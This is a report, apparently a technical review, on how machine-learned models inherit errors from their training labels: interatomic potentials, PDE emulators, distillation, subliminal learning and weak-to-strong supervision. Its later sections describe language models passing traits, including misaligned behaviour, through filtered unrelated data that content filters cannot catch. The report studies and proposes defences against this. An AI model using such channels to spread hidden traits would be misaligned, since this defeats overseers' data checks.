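Systematic softening is an error in potentials that does not come from the functional. A potential with this error underestimates how steeply the energy rises when atoms move away from their resting positions. Citing work by Deng and colleagues, Creed and colleagues attribute it to training sets that consist mostly of structures near equilibrium, and so contain few examples of atoms far from their resting positions.

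Softening affects many properties. Near equilibrium, a displacement x raises the energy by roughly ½kx², where k is the stiffness. Vibration frequencies are proportional to √k, so a potential whose stiffness is 20% too low gives frequencies about 11% too low. A softened potential also underestimates forces, defect energies and the energy barriers that atoms cross when they move through a crystal.

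Softening comes from the choice of training structures, since PBE could label the missing ones well. Comparing the model with PBE on distorted structures reveals the softening, and training on more PBE labels for such structures should reduce it. Neither step would help with hafnium dioxide's false ground state. Creed and colleagues say that OMat24, a large dataset with many distorted and high-energy structures, resolved the softening.

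Nong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials*, are less convinced that near-equilibrium sampling is the cause. They tested nine potentials on more than 150,000 crystals, starting from the most stable atomic positions according to DFT. Six of the potentials were trained on a dataset called MPtrj, which includes 93% of these crystals. The test measured energy above the hull, which is how far a crystal's energy lies above that of the most stable combination of competing materials.

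The most accurate potential had an average error of 12 meV per atom when the atoms stayed in place. When the potential could move the atoms and reshape the crystal to lower the energy, the error rose to 27 meV. For crystals whose symmetry leaves the atoms little freedom to move, the error rose only from 11 to 14 meV, but for those with more freedom it rose from 12 to 41 meV. Most of the potentials underestimated the energies, and this persisted in models trained on OMat24.

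Part of this may be unavoidable. Relaxing a structure moves it downhill on the potential's own energy surface, so its predicted energy can only fall. If the surface has small random errors, relaxation tends to end where the predicted energy is too low, especially when the structure has more freedom to move. Relaxation therefore turns random fitting errors into a systematic underestimate, even when every label is correct. The effect can partly cancel in energies above the hull, since the competing materials relax too.

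The two accounts are also partly compatible. Softening originally referred to errors in forces, vibrations and barriers, and OMat24 could have largely fixed those without fixing errors in the energies of relaxed crystals.

### Scoring potentials against experiments

Most benchmarks score interatomic potentials against DFT, much as researchers score AI weather models against ERA5. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) instead used about 1,500 minerals whose structures are known from experiments. It simulated each mineral with six potentials, at its measured temperature and pressure where available, and compared the resulting densities and crystal dimensions with the measured ones.

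Two older potentials, CHGNet and M3GNet, failed on more than 85% of the minerals, because the simulation broke down or gave an error above 100%. ORB and MatterSim completed every simulation. But even the best potentials had average density errors above the 2–3% that the team considers acceptable in practice. These averages exclude the failed simulations, which makes the potentials that failed most often look more accurate than they are. Scores on Matbench Discovery, a popular benchmark based on DFT, predicted accuracy against experiments poorly.

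A smaller comparison, covering ten minerals, suggests that DFT accounts for only about half of the potentials' error in density. The potentials' average error was 5.2%, while DFT's own was 2.5%. A potential that copied DFT perfectly would also have had an error of 2.5%.

The inherited share may be somewhat larger than this suggests, because the DFT values describe crystals without thermal motion, while the potentials' values come from simulations at real temperatures. Materials usually expand as they warm, and PBE tends to make crystals too large, so leaving out the expansion can hide part of PBE's error. Ten minerals are also a small sample.

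The potentials did much worse on resistance to shearing. For calcite, their error was 189%, compared with 2% for DFT. For lead it was −537%, which implies a negative stiffness, compared with 15% for DFT. Stiffness depends on how forces change as a crystal deforms, and a model can fit forces well while getting their rate of change wrong. ORB, for example, gave some of the best densities, but its stiffness errors exceeded 80%. Mannan and colleagues point out that ORB predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy.

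They also found that potentials usually predicted bond lengths best for pairs of elements that were common in the training data, especially pairs involving oxygen. Some common pairs of metals were exceptions, possibly because of how the data was labeled. For eight metals, including iron and nickel, the dataset's creators applied a correction called Hubbard U to PBE only if the material also contained oxygen or fluorine. The potential therefore has to fit two incompatible sets of energies and join them smoothly.

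### Calibrating potentials on experiments

If the functional causes the errors, one remedy is to learn from several functionals and use measurements to decide how far to trust each. In *Errors that matter*, Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026) trained five potentials on labels from PBE, PBEsol, PBE with Hubbard U, r²SCAN (a revised SCAN), and r²SCAN-D3, which adds a correction for weak long-range attraction.

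Two of these potentials share an architecture and a database of structures, but one was trained on PBE labels and the other on r²SCAN labels. For the spacing of atoms in solids, the PBE potential had a typical error of 0.08 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), the same as direct PBE calculations. The r²SCAN potential's typical error was 0.03 ångströms. We would expect these results if the PBE potential had inherited its error from its labels.

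The result was different for cohesive energy, the energy it takes to pull a solid apart into single atoms. Both potentials had a typical error of 0.53 electronvolts per atom, about twice the 0.26 of direct PBE calculations. Most of the training data describe slightly distorted solids, so the potentials were trained on little information about isolated atoms, and changing the functional made no difference.

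To combine the five potentials, Kellner and colleagues weighted their predictions:

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w₅y₅, where w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅ = 1

They fitted the weights to reference values for 222 molecules and 44 solids, after removing some outliers. Since the weights must add up to 1, only four of them are free, so a few trusted labels can be enough. The fit also determines how far the weights may plausibly vary. For each measurement, with prediction error d and stated uncertainty σ, the fit minimises

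d²/σ² + log σ²

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with the stated uncertainty, and the second penalises needless uncertainty. Because the calibration uses the potentials' own predictions, it covers fitting errors as well as errors of the functionals.

The team then simulated 21 liquids, none of which had been used in liquid form for the calibration. They left arsenic out of the density comparison because some potentials failed on it.

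| Potential | Typical density error (g/cm³) |
|---|---|
| PBEsol | 0.80 |
| PBE with Hubbard U | 0.57 |
| PBE | 0.56 |
| r²SCAN | 0.52 |
| r²SCAN-D3 | 0.44 |
| Calibrated blend | 0.44 |

The blend only matched the best single potential, but it is still useful because finding the right weights required no measurements of liquids. PBEsol did well on the spacing of atoms in solids but came last here, so choosing a functional based on one property would have been risky.

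The uncertainty estimates are arguably the bigger gain. They were generally larger for liquids with larger errors, and those errors differed more than tenfold between liquids. Estimates of how well a potential fits DFT cannot indicate the full error in this way, because they leave out the error of the DFT functional itself.

However, the method cannot detect an error that all five potentials share. If they all predict 7.0 g/cm³ for a liquid whose density is 6.5, every allowed blend also predicts 7.0, with a stated uncertainty of zero. The five functionals are fairly closely related, which makes shared errors more likely. Kellner and colleagues recommend adding more diverse ones.

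### An emulator more accurate than its solver

A fluid simulator, or solver, divides space into a grid and time into steps, and this causes errors even when its equations are exactly right. Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, showed that an emulator trained only on a crude solver's output can be more accurate than the solver. They measure this with the superiority ratio:

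ξ(t) = emulator's average error after t steps / training solver's average error after t steps

Both errors are relative to an exact solution or a more accurate solver. A ratio below 1 means the emulator is more accurate than the simulator that labeled its training data.

Their simplest example uses the advection equation,

∂u/∂t + c ∂u/∂x = 0

which describes a pattern u moving at constant speed c without changing shape. Let C be the number of grid cells that the pattern crosses in one time step. The training solver is implicit, meaning that it has to solve for all the new values together:

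(1 + C) × new value in cell i − C × new value in cell i−1 = old value in cell i

This method is stable for any time step, but it wrongly shrinks waves, especially short ones. The emulator has a simpler, explicit form, which calculates each new value directly from two old ones:

new value in cell i = a × old value in cell i + b × old value in cell i−1

Koehler and Thuerey fit a and b to the solver's output for waves of a single length. In one step, the solver multiplies a wave by 1/(1 + C − Ce^(−iθ)), where i in the exponent is the imaginary unit and θ is 2π divided by the wavelength in cells. The emulator multiplies it by a + be^(−iθ). Setting these equal at the training wavelength gives

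a = (1 − C + 4Cs²)/D and b = C/D

where s = sin(θ/2) and D = 1 + 4C(1 + C)s². The emulator then matches the solver exactly on the training waves, including its error, but differs from it on others. With C = 0.5, the formulas give these results for a single step:

| Training wavelength | Test wavelength | Height kept by solver | Height kept by emulator | Superiority ratio for height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
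| 20 cells | 20 cells | 96.5% | 96.5% | 1.0 |
| 20 cells | 5 cells | 70.1% | 79.1% | 0.70 |
| 5 cells | 20 cells | 96.5% | 82.2% | 5.1 |

The correct value is always 100%. An emulator trained on long waves handles short ones better than the solver does, because its form cannot reproduce the solver's excessive shrinking of short waves. But an emulator trained on short waves is much worse than the solver on long ones. The emulator trained on long waves also has a serious flaw. Its coefficients add up to 0.977, so it would remove 2.3% of a uniform field at every step, while the solver would leave the field unchanged.

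Much of the improvement comes from the form the researchers chose. The standard explicit method, which can be derived from the equation without training a model, has a = b = 0.5 when C = 0.5. It keeps 80.9% of the 5-cell wave's height, slightly more than the emulator does. When Koehler and Thuerey trained the same form on data from this explicit method, the emulator recovered the method and the ratio was 1.

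Broader training data also reduced the advantage. In a test on waves that repeat five times across the domain, an emulator trained only on the longest wave had a ratio of 0.57. Adding shorter waves to the training data raised the ratio to 0.81 when the data covered the five longest waves, 1.00 when it covered the seven longest and 2.30 when it covered the twenty longest.

Neural networks can also outperform the solver by accumulating errors more slowly. In tests on the same waves as in training, nearly all the networks were no better than the solver at first but became more accurate than it after a few steps. As with label errors in general, how much of the solver's error a network filtered out depended on the network's flexibility. One type of network represents its input as a sum of waves. With only one wave frequency available in its internal layers, it could not learn the task, and its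 error after ten steps was 6.35 times the solver's. With two frequencies, its error fell to 0.59 times the solver's. With twelve, it rose to 0.88 times, because the network could copy more of the solver's error.

### Learning shocks from smooth data

The Burgers equation is a harder test. Each part of a wave moves at a speed that depends on its height, so the wave steepens until it forms a shock, an almost vertical front. At each time step, an implicit solver has to solve a nonlinear problem by repeatedly refining a guess. Koehler and Thuerey's training solver stops after one refinement, so it moves shocks at the wrong speed. Their reference solver continues until the answer settles.

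They trained a network called a UNet only on the first, smooth states from the crude solver. It went on to predict the movement of shocks more accurately than the solver had. The advantage lasted from the second step to about the sixth, and by the eighth step the network was slightly worse. The team then repeated the test with better training solvers:

| Iterations per step in training solver | Lowest ratio after the first step | Ratio at step 8 |
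|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 1.84 |

A second iteration removed most of the advantage, and a third removed all of it. The ratio divides by the solver's error, which shrinks with each iteration, while the network still has its own fitting errors. The lost advantage therefore does not mean that better labels made the emulator worse.

The network's design mattered too. With the crudest solver, one convolutional network, which combines values from neighbouring cells, had a ratio of 0.65 after ten steps. A transformer, which has no built-in preference for nearby cells, did worse than the solver from the second step on, and its ratio reached 1.68.

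Koehler and Thuerey suggest that the UNet implicitly corrects the unfinished calculation. The choice of training data probably also helped. The one-iteration solver is fairly accurate while the wave is smooth, and its error peaks when the shock forms, so the UNet learned from the solver's better labels and none of its worst. The successful advection emulator likewise learned from long waves, on which the solver is most accurate. In both cases, the emulator's form had to make what it learned generalize to inputs where the solver does badly.

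*From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026), a thesis by the superiority study's first author, sets out when an emulator can be more accurate than the solver that produced its training data. The solver's error must be large enough to leave room for improvement, and it must follow a pattern that the emulator's form does not readily copy. The emulator's form must also suit the true dynamics. Even when these conditions are met, the advantage holds only for some inputs and some numbers of steps. Many published benchmarks cannot detect it because they provide a fixed dataset without a more accurate solver to compare against.

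### Errors in the law and errors in its solution

In all these experiments, the training solver and the reference solve the same equation. The emulators avoided errors in the numerical solution, but the experiments did not test whether emulators can avoid errors in the equation itself. There are good reasons to expect those errors to be harder to remove.

Suppose an advection solver is perfect except that someone has set its speed 10% above the true speed c. Its labels then show patterns that move at 1.1c without changing shape. An emulator whose form suits motion at speed c suits motion at 1.1c equally well, so it learns the wrong speed. Training only on long waves or using a finer grid does not help, because the waves still move too fast. In terms of the earlier projection formula, the emulator can represent almost all of the error.

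Hafnium dioxide fits this account well. PBE replaces part of the true energy law with an approximation, and Tang and colleagues solved the resulting equations precisely enough that numerical error is an unlikely cause. Potentials with several architectures, trained by different groups on different collections of structures, all predicted that the wrong crystal was the most stable. A developer could leave low-density crystals out of the training data, much as Koehler and Thuerey left out shocks. But nothing in the form of an interatomic potential would make it predict the true energies of those crystals rather than PBE's.

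The evidence does not show that models trained on simulators usually avoid the simulators' numerical errors. Koehler and Thuerey cite earlier research in which networks learned the numerical artifacts in their simulation data. The potential eqV2, which was trained on OMat24, overestimates the energies of some crystals, and Nong and colleagues suspect a related cause. Many of the DFT calculations in OMat24 used coarse settings and stopped before the atoms had settled, and a variant of eqV2 trained on other data does not have the problem.

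A trained model's limits can sometimes keep it from learning an error in the simulator's physics, but they may also keep it from learning some of the correct physics. Kellner and colleagues' potentials consider only neighbouring atoms within 4.5 ångströms at each stage of the calculation, and their range is too short for solid noble gases to form. Such a potential could not fully learn either the real long-range attraction or a functional's error in it.

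The line between resolution errors and physics errors is not always clear. ERA5's rain formula produces too much drizzle because of the model's limited resolution, but the formula acts as part of the model's physics, and AI weather models trained on ERA5 learned to reproduce the excess drizzle.

The hafnium dioxide and Burgers shock experiments also differ in many ways besides the type of error, including the design of the student models and the choice of training data. A cleaner test would train the same emulator design separately on two versions of one solver, one with a slightly wrong coefficient and one that stops before finishing its calculation, and compare both emulators with an accurate solution of the correct equation. Neither Koehler and Thuerey nor Tang and colleagues ran such a test.

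## Distillation from one neural network to another

A neural network that classifies images or writes text gives a probability for every possible answer, whereas a physics simulator usually gives one answer per input. In distillation, the student can learn from the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers. Developers often use distillation to make a smaller, cheaper model, so the student tends to have less capacity than its teacher.

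### Labels and probabilities

The simplest kind of distillation uses the teacher's top answer as the label. The student can instead match all the teacher's probabilities by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ qₐ log(qₐ / pₐ)

where qₐ is the probability that the teacher gives to answer a, and pₐ is the student's. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise, so a fully flexible student copies the teacher's probabilities exactly. Yamamoto and Wainwright credit this method to Hinton and colleagues in 2015 and note that it generally works better than using labels alone.

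Suppose a teacher gives a photo a 70% chance of showing a husky, 28% a wolf and 2% a car. The label is just "husky". A student trained on the probabilities can also learn that huskies look like wolves and not like cars, and that this photo is fairly hard to classify.

A teacher network's probabilities can pass on errors that don't appear in its most likely label. If the teacher associates water with ducks, it might give a photo of a boat on water a 60% probability of being a boat and a 40% probability of being a duck. The most likely label is correct, but a student network that matches the probabilities also learns to associate water with ducks.

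When the teacher's label is wrong, its probabilities can make the error easier to correct. Developers often train the student on both true labels and the teacher's probabilities, giving weight λ to the loss on the true labels and 1 − λ to the loss on the probabilities. The output that minimizes the combined loss is λy + (1 − λ)q, where y is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and q is the teacher's probability for each answer. Suppose the teacher gives huskies in snow a 55% chance of being wolves and a 45% chance of being huskies. With λ = 0.2, the student's target for "husky" is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.56, so it gets the answer right. If the teacher supplied only the label "wolf", the target for "husky" would be 0.2 and the student would get the answer wrong.

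A language model generates text by drawing each word, or part of a word, at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Training a student model on these samples gives the same result on average as training it on the probabilities themselves, but the sampling adds random error, so the student needs more examples.

*PCoreSet* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies how a teacher's bias passes to the student through the mixed loss. The teachers were vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. Their probabilities fell into a few clusters and left much of the possible range empty. Kang and colleagues prove that if a teacher's cluster has centre μ and radius r, the student's outputs lie within (1 − λ)r + ε of λy + (1 − λ)μ, where y is the true label, λ is its weight in the loss, and ε is the student's largest fitting error. True labels therefore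 move and shrink the teacher's clusters without removing them. Most training images in this setting have no true label, and on those the student's target is the teacher's output.

Distillation improved results on all 11 of the paper's datasets, so the inherited bias was worth accepting. The bias also affected which images were worth sending to human annotators. Several popular selection methods did worse than choosing at random. One of these was choosing the images on which the student was least certain, which fits the earlier point that low confidence is a poor guide to blind spots. Only the paper's own method consistently beat random choice. It picks the images whose probabilities are furthest from those of any image already labeled.

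### Does debiasing survive distillation?

Models often rely on cues that happen to predict the label in their training data. Waterbirds, a dataset of composite photos, mostly shows water birds in front of water, so a model can score well by using the background. Debiasing methods are designed to prevent this. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) tested whether a student learns its teacher's resistance to such cues.

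| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Say whether a person has blond hair | Gender |
| Waterbirds | Tell water birds from land birds | Background |
| MNLI | Say whether one sentence follows from another | Shared words, negation |
| QQP | Say whether two questions mean the same | Shared words |

The experiments used ordinary training and eight debiasing methods on five sizes each of two families of language models (BERT and T5) and two of image models (ResNet and ViT). The smallest BERT has 2 layers and the largest has 24. Bias was measured by the spurious gap, which is a model's score on ordinary test data minus its score on examples where a spurious cue misleads.

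Cheng and colleagues found that students scored on average 5.1 points below their teachers on ordinary data and 7.3 points below them on misleading examples. They conclude that students become more biased than their teachers, and they report a 12.7-point difference in spurious gap. That figure is hard to reconcile with the other two, which imply a gap only 2.2 points wider. Even if the study averaged absolute differences, the result could not exceed about 12.4. The direction of this result is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

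A larger teacher did not reliably help. For the smallest students under ordinary training, replacing a medium teacher with the next size up widened the spurious gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

### Why a smaller student can be more biased

Cheng and colleagues suggest two reasons. A small student may lack the capacity to learn what a large teacher does, and combining a debiasing objective with distillation may leave training stuck in a poor solution.

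A simplified version of the Waterbirds task shows how capacity matters. Let s be +1 if the bird has the shape of a water bird and −1 if it has the shape of a land bird, and let b be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. s and b agree in 95% of photos. The teacher's score is 0.9s + 0.1b, and a positive score means "water bird". The teacher is always right because shape outweighs background.

Now suppose the student is too small to recognise shapes and can output only a multiple of b. With squared loss, the best multiple is the average of b times the teacher's score. The average of s × b is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the multiple is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.91. The student is right on 95% of ordinary photos and wrong on every photo with an unusual background, although its teacher made no mistakes.

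The student inherited very little of this bias. Training on the true labels, or on the outputs of a teacher that ignored the background, would have produced a student with a score of 0.9b. Nearly all the bias comes from what the student cannot represent, which is the term Qf in the earlier projection formula.

To separate the effect of distillation from the effect of the student's size, Cheng and colleagues trained models of the same size as the students without a teacher. The distilled students did 1.4 points better than these models on ordinary data and about the same on misleading examples, and the spurious gaps differed by only 2.2 points. This suggests that most of the difference between teachers and students came from the students' size and relatively little from distillation. A developer who tested only on ordinary data would see distillation improve the model and miss the lack of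 progress on misleading examples.

Cheng and colleagues tried three remedies. Training on data in which the cue was less predictive reduced the reported difference in spurious gap from 12.7 to 8.2 points. Distilling through a series of gradually smaller models reduced it to 9.9, and starting the student from the teacher's weights to 11.5. The example above shows why changing the data can work well. If shape and background agreed in only half the photos, the average of s × b would be zero and the student's score would be 0.1b.

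### Using the teacher to estimate errors

In the methods so far, the student imitates its teacher. Yamamoto and Wainwright's alternative, residual-as-teacher, uses the teacher to estimate the student's errors instead.

Their setting has labeled source inputs and unlabeled target inputs, which may look rather different. Ordinary matching trains a teacher on the source labels, uses it to label the target inputs and trains the student on the result. Residual-as-teacher repeats the following loop:

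1. Run the student on the source inputs and subtract the labels from its outputs to get its errors.
2. Train the teacher to predict these errors from the inputs.
3. Use the teacher to estimate the student's errors on the target inputs.
4. Subtract some or all of each estimated error from the student's output, and train the student on the corrected values.

Suppose the teacher smooths its data so heavily that it returns only half of whatever it is trained to predict. With matching, the student learns 0.5f, where f is the truth, and more data will not help. With residual-as-teacher, a student that starts at zero has an error of −f. The teacher estimates this as −0.5f, and subtracting the estimate moves the student to 0.5f. The remaining error is −0.5f, which the teacher estimates as −0.25f, so the student moves to 0.75f, and the next round moves it to 0.875f. The teacher is still as biased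 as before, but each round it halves only the error that remains, so after ten rounds the student has reached 99.9% of the truth.

The training loop cannot correct an error that the teacher misses completely. If the teacher corrects none of the error instead of half, the student's error stays the same.

Yamamoto and Wainwright's theorem compares matching with residual-as-teacher when teacher and student both use a flexible form of ridge regression and the teacher's penalty is fixed. In some of these problems, the error from matching stays above a positive constant, while the error of a well-tuned residual-as-teacher student falls to zero as the number n of source labels grows. No method using the same data can improve on that student's rate by more than a constant factor. In one standard case, where source and target inputs are alike, the student's mean squared error falls in proportion to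 n^(−2/3), so a thousand times as many labels reduce it to a hundredth of its size.

They also tested the method on ImageNette, a set of 13,394 photos in ten easily distinguished classes. The source photos were clean, and the target photos had one of five levels of pixelation or distortion. A pretrained network turned each photo into 40 numbers, which the teacher and student models took as input. The student was a linear classifier. The teachers were small networks that the researchers had deliberately weakened by passing the 40 numbers through a layer of 4 or 16 units.

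Matching did slightly better than residual-as-teacher at low levels of corruption but fell behind as corruption increased. Residual-as-teacher helped with both teachers on pixelated photos, while on distorted photos its advantage was much larger with the 4-unit teacher. The results fit the theory, but the test is rather artificial. The published curves also compare only these two methods, although one could have trained the student directly on the source labels.

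Residual-as-teacher depends on those labels having no systematic error, though its proof allows random error. If every source label were 1.5 degrees too low, step 1 would measure the student's distance from the wrong values, and the loop would move the student toward them. The method removes the teacher's bias, so it is useful to a developer who has a good set of trusted labels for one kind of input and needs predictions for another, but it can't help someone who is using a teacher because trusted labels don't exist.

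### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up something from its teacher that appears nowhere in the training data. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the original design:

1. Give a language model an instruction such as "You love owls", and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
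2. Discard any reply that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the remaining replies, without the instruction about owls.
4. Ask the fine-tuned copy to name its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. The effect also occurred with code and with step-by-step solutions to maths problems. Teacher models fine-tuned to behave badly in general also passed on this behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

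Teacher and student normally have to start from the same base model. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small change v, which changes its outputs on number prompts by Jv, where the matrix J measures how sensitive those outputs are to each weight. A student that starts from the same base and takes one step of gradient training with squared loss changes its weights by ηJᵀJv, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

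v · ηJᵀJv = η‖Jv‖²

which is never negative. Learning the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and this can change its answers on other subjects. In a student with a different base model, the same outputs depend on the weights in another way, so the argument fails.

An instruction can have an effect similar to changing a teacher's weights, though it leaves them unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a vector pointing in a similar direction. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues) traces the signal in the data to the roughly 5–18% of tokens (here, pieces of the number lists) at which teachers with different traits would make different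 predictions.

Some reports describe transfer between different base models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) says this can happen when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Gisler and colleagues point out that in one such experiment the filtered text still contained associations with the trait, so the students may have learned it from the content.

A student does not always inherit the trait that researchers gave its teacher. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that were told to love cats or to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teacher did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. These students seem to have learned the subject of cats more than an attitude towards them. Attitude did matter for the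 colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers when their teacher was told to love it and 3% when it was told to hate it.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training changed the probability of each of 30 possible answers. In 75% of its 900 comparisons, another answer, often a related one, gained more probability than the teacher's own trait. For example, training on numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald raised the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

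A student can also pick up more complex behaviour from its teacher. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training only on unrelated text sampled from the teacher raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. On another task, predicting the output of a small random network, the effect was significant only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities. The student remained worse than its teacher in every case.

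### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary prose, which is more typical training data than lists of random numbers. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, so the meaning of each paraphrase was fixed in advance. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words connected with the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on paraphrases by a teacher with no instruction about animals.

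| Animal | Increase over the comparison student (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The team then used sentences that insulted the animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious. The students still came to prefer it, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Paraphrases of the same insults by the neutral teacher caused no significant change, so repeated mentions of the animal don't explain this.

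The teachers could have softened the insults. A second automatic judge checking for this rejected only 1–2% of the paraphrases, and a manual check of those it flagged found nine clear cases of softened or reversed sentiment. But nobody hand-checked a sample of the accepted paraphrases, so subtler differences in meaning remain possible.

Only two of the five animals showed a strong effect. The statistical tests measure variation between questions, not between training runs, but Nief and colleagues found that results on number sequences depend heavily on which random sample of the teacher's output the student receives. The small effects for elephants and wolves could easily be noise from this sampling. The dolphin result is more convincing because it appeared with two separate sets of sentences.

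### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-cost method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The matrix B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is called the rank. The number α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 65,536.

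They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 10,000 number sequences per run and varied the rank. The table shows how often the student named the teacher's animal:

| LoRA rank | Cat | Wolf | Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9.5% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 1.0% | 16.6% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 20.8% | 22.8% |
| 32 | 12.3% | 50.4% | 21.1% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 37.1% | 71.9% |
| 512 | 1.8% | 10.3% | 6.5% |

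For each animal the effect peaked at some intermediate rank and then faded, and with full fine-tuning it disappeared.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of each conversation, which by default identifies the model as Qwen. At rank 32, the wolf student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the prompt used in training, but in only 19.9% when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT. Using the name "Claude" in both training and testing strengthened the effect for wolves and removed it for cats. When the researchers applied the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect remained.

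A reply on the forum LessWrong, *subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right …*, challenges the conclusion about LoRA. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank. Under their convention for scaling the correction, lower ranks need larger learning rates. The reply used the same base model and first reproduced the rise and fall with 10,000 examples. Choosing the best learning rate for each rank restored the effect at low ranks, but no learning rate produced it at rank 256 or with full fine-tuning.

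More data restored the effect there too. With 250,000 examples, it appeared at every LoRA rank. As the number of examples grew to a million, the effect under full fine-tuning came close to the same strength. Repeating the same 10,000 examples up to 40 times helped less than using 25,800 different ones twice. This makes sense if the signal lies in rare tokens, because repetition adds no new rare tokens.

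Part of the disagreement may also come from how researchers measure the effect. In one of the reply's full fine-tuning runs, the probability of "cat" rose steadily from the start, but the model almost never answered "cat" in the first thousand steps. The usual sampling settings exclude unlikely words, so an experiment that only counts answers can miss a trait that is already developing. Nief and colleagues counted answers and saw almost no effect in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, while Zhao and Zhong measured probabilities in the same model and found a pattern of transfer between related traits.

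The reply is good evidence that subliminal learning does not depend on LoRA. But full fine-tuning needed up to 100 times as many examples as Nief and colleagues had used, and the reply picked the best learning rate for each rank, so a typical developer might not see the same results. The reply did not vary the system prompt, so Nief and colleagues' evidence that the effect is sensitive to context still stands. We also don't know how either finding applies to OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent effects, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

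### When every label is correct

Subliminal learning differs from the inherited errors in the rest of this report because the labels need not contain any errors. In the notation used earlier, e(x) can be zero on every training input. A random list of numbers has no correct continuation, and a sentence has many faithful paraphrases. Which of these acceptable outputs the teacher produces depends slightly on its other traits. The effect on the student appears when someone asks it about a different subject.

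Checking the training data against trusted labels would therefore find nothing to correct, and content filters fail for the same reason. Residual-as-teacher would not help either, since the student makes no measurable error on the training task.

Subliminal learning also differs in that it mostly affects students that start from the same base model as their teacher, whereas ERA5's drizzle error passes to any emulator flexible enough to represent it. Subliminal learning is therefore a particular concern when developers use a model to generate training data for its successor. Using a teacher from another model family should largely avoid the problem, though such a teacher can still pass on ordinary label errors.

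Other precautions involve examining the models or varying the data. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each dataset and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Schrodi and colleagues found that mixing data from several teachers, or rewording the prompts, suppressed most of the effect. Amjith and colleagues developed a method that searches for words favoured by the changes in a student's weights, and it identified the trait in nearly every student they tested. But each student had learned from a teacher with a single, deliberately chosen trait, and an unknown trait in an ordinary model may be harder to find.

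## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

In distillation, the teacher is usually the more capable model. Developers increasingly face the opposite case, because people now judge the work of AI systems that outperform them on some tasks. Chatbots are trained partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot trains to score well with the reward model. RLHF works well only when people can tell which answer is better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where no human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run.

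Researchers can't easily study directly how human errors would affect a strong model, because they seldom have correct answers to the questions people get wrong. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model makes mistakes on questions whose answers the researchers know, so they can check which mistakes a larger model copies.

Researchers had reason to hope that a strong model would not copy all of the weaker model's errors. A model that can write complex code, for example, probably already has some grasp of whether code does what the user asked, so the labels only have to show it which of its abilities to use.

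### Performance gap recovered

The standard score in these experiments is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which compares three accuracies:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

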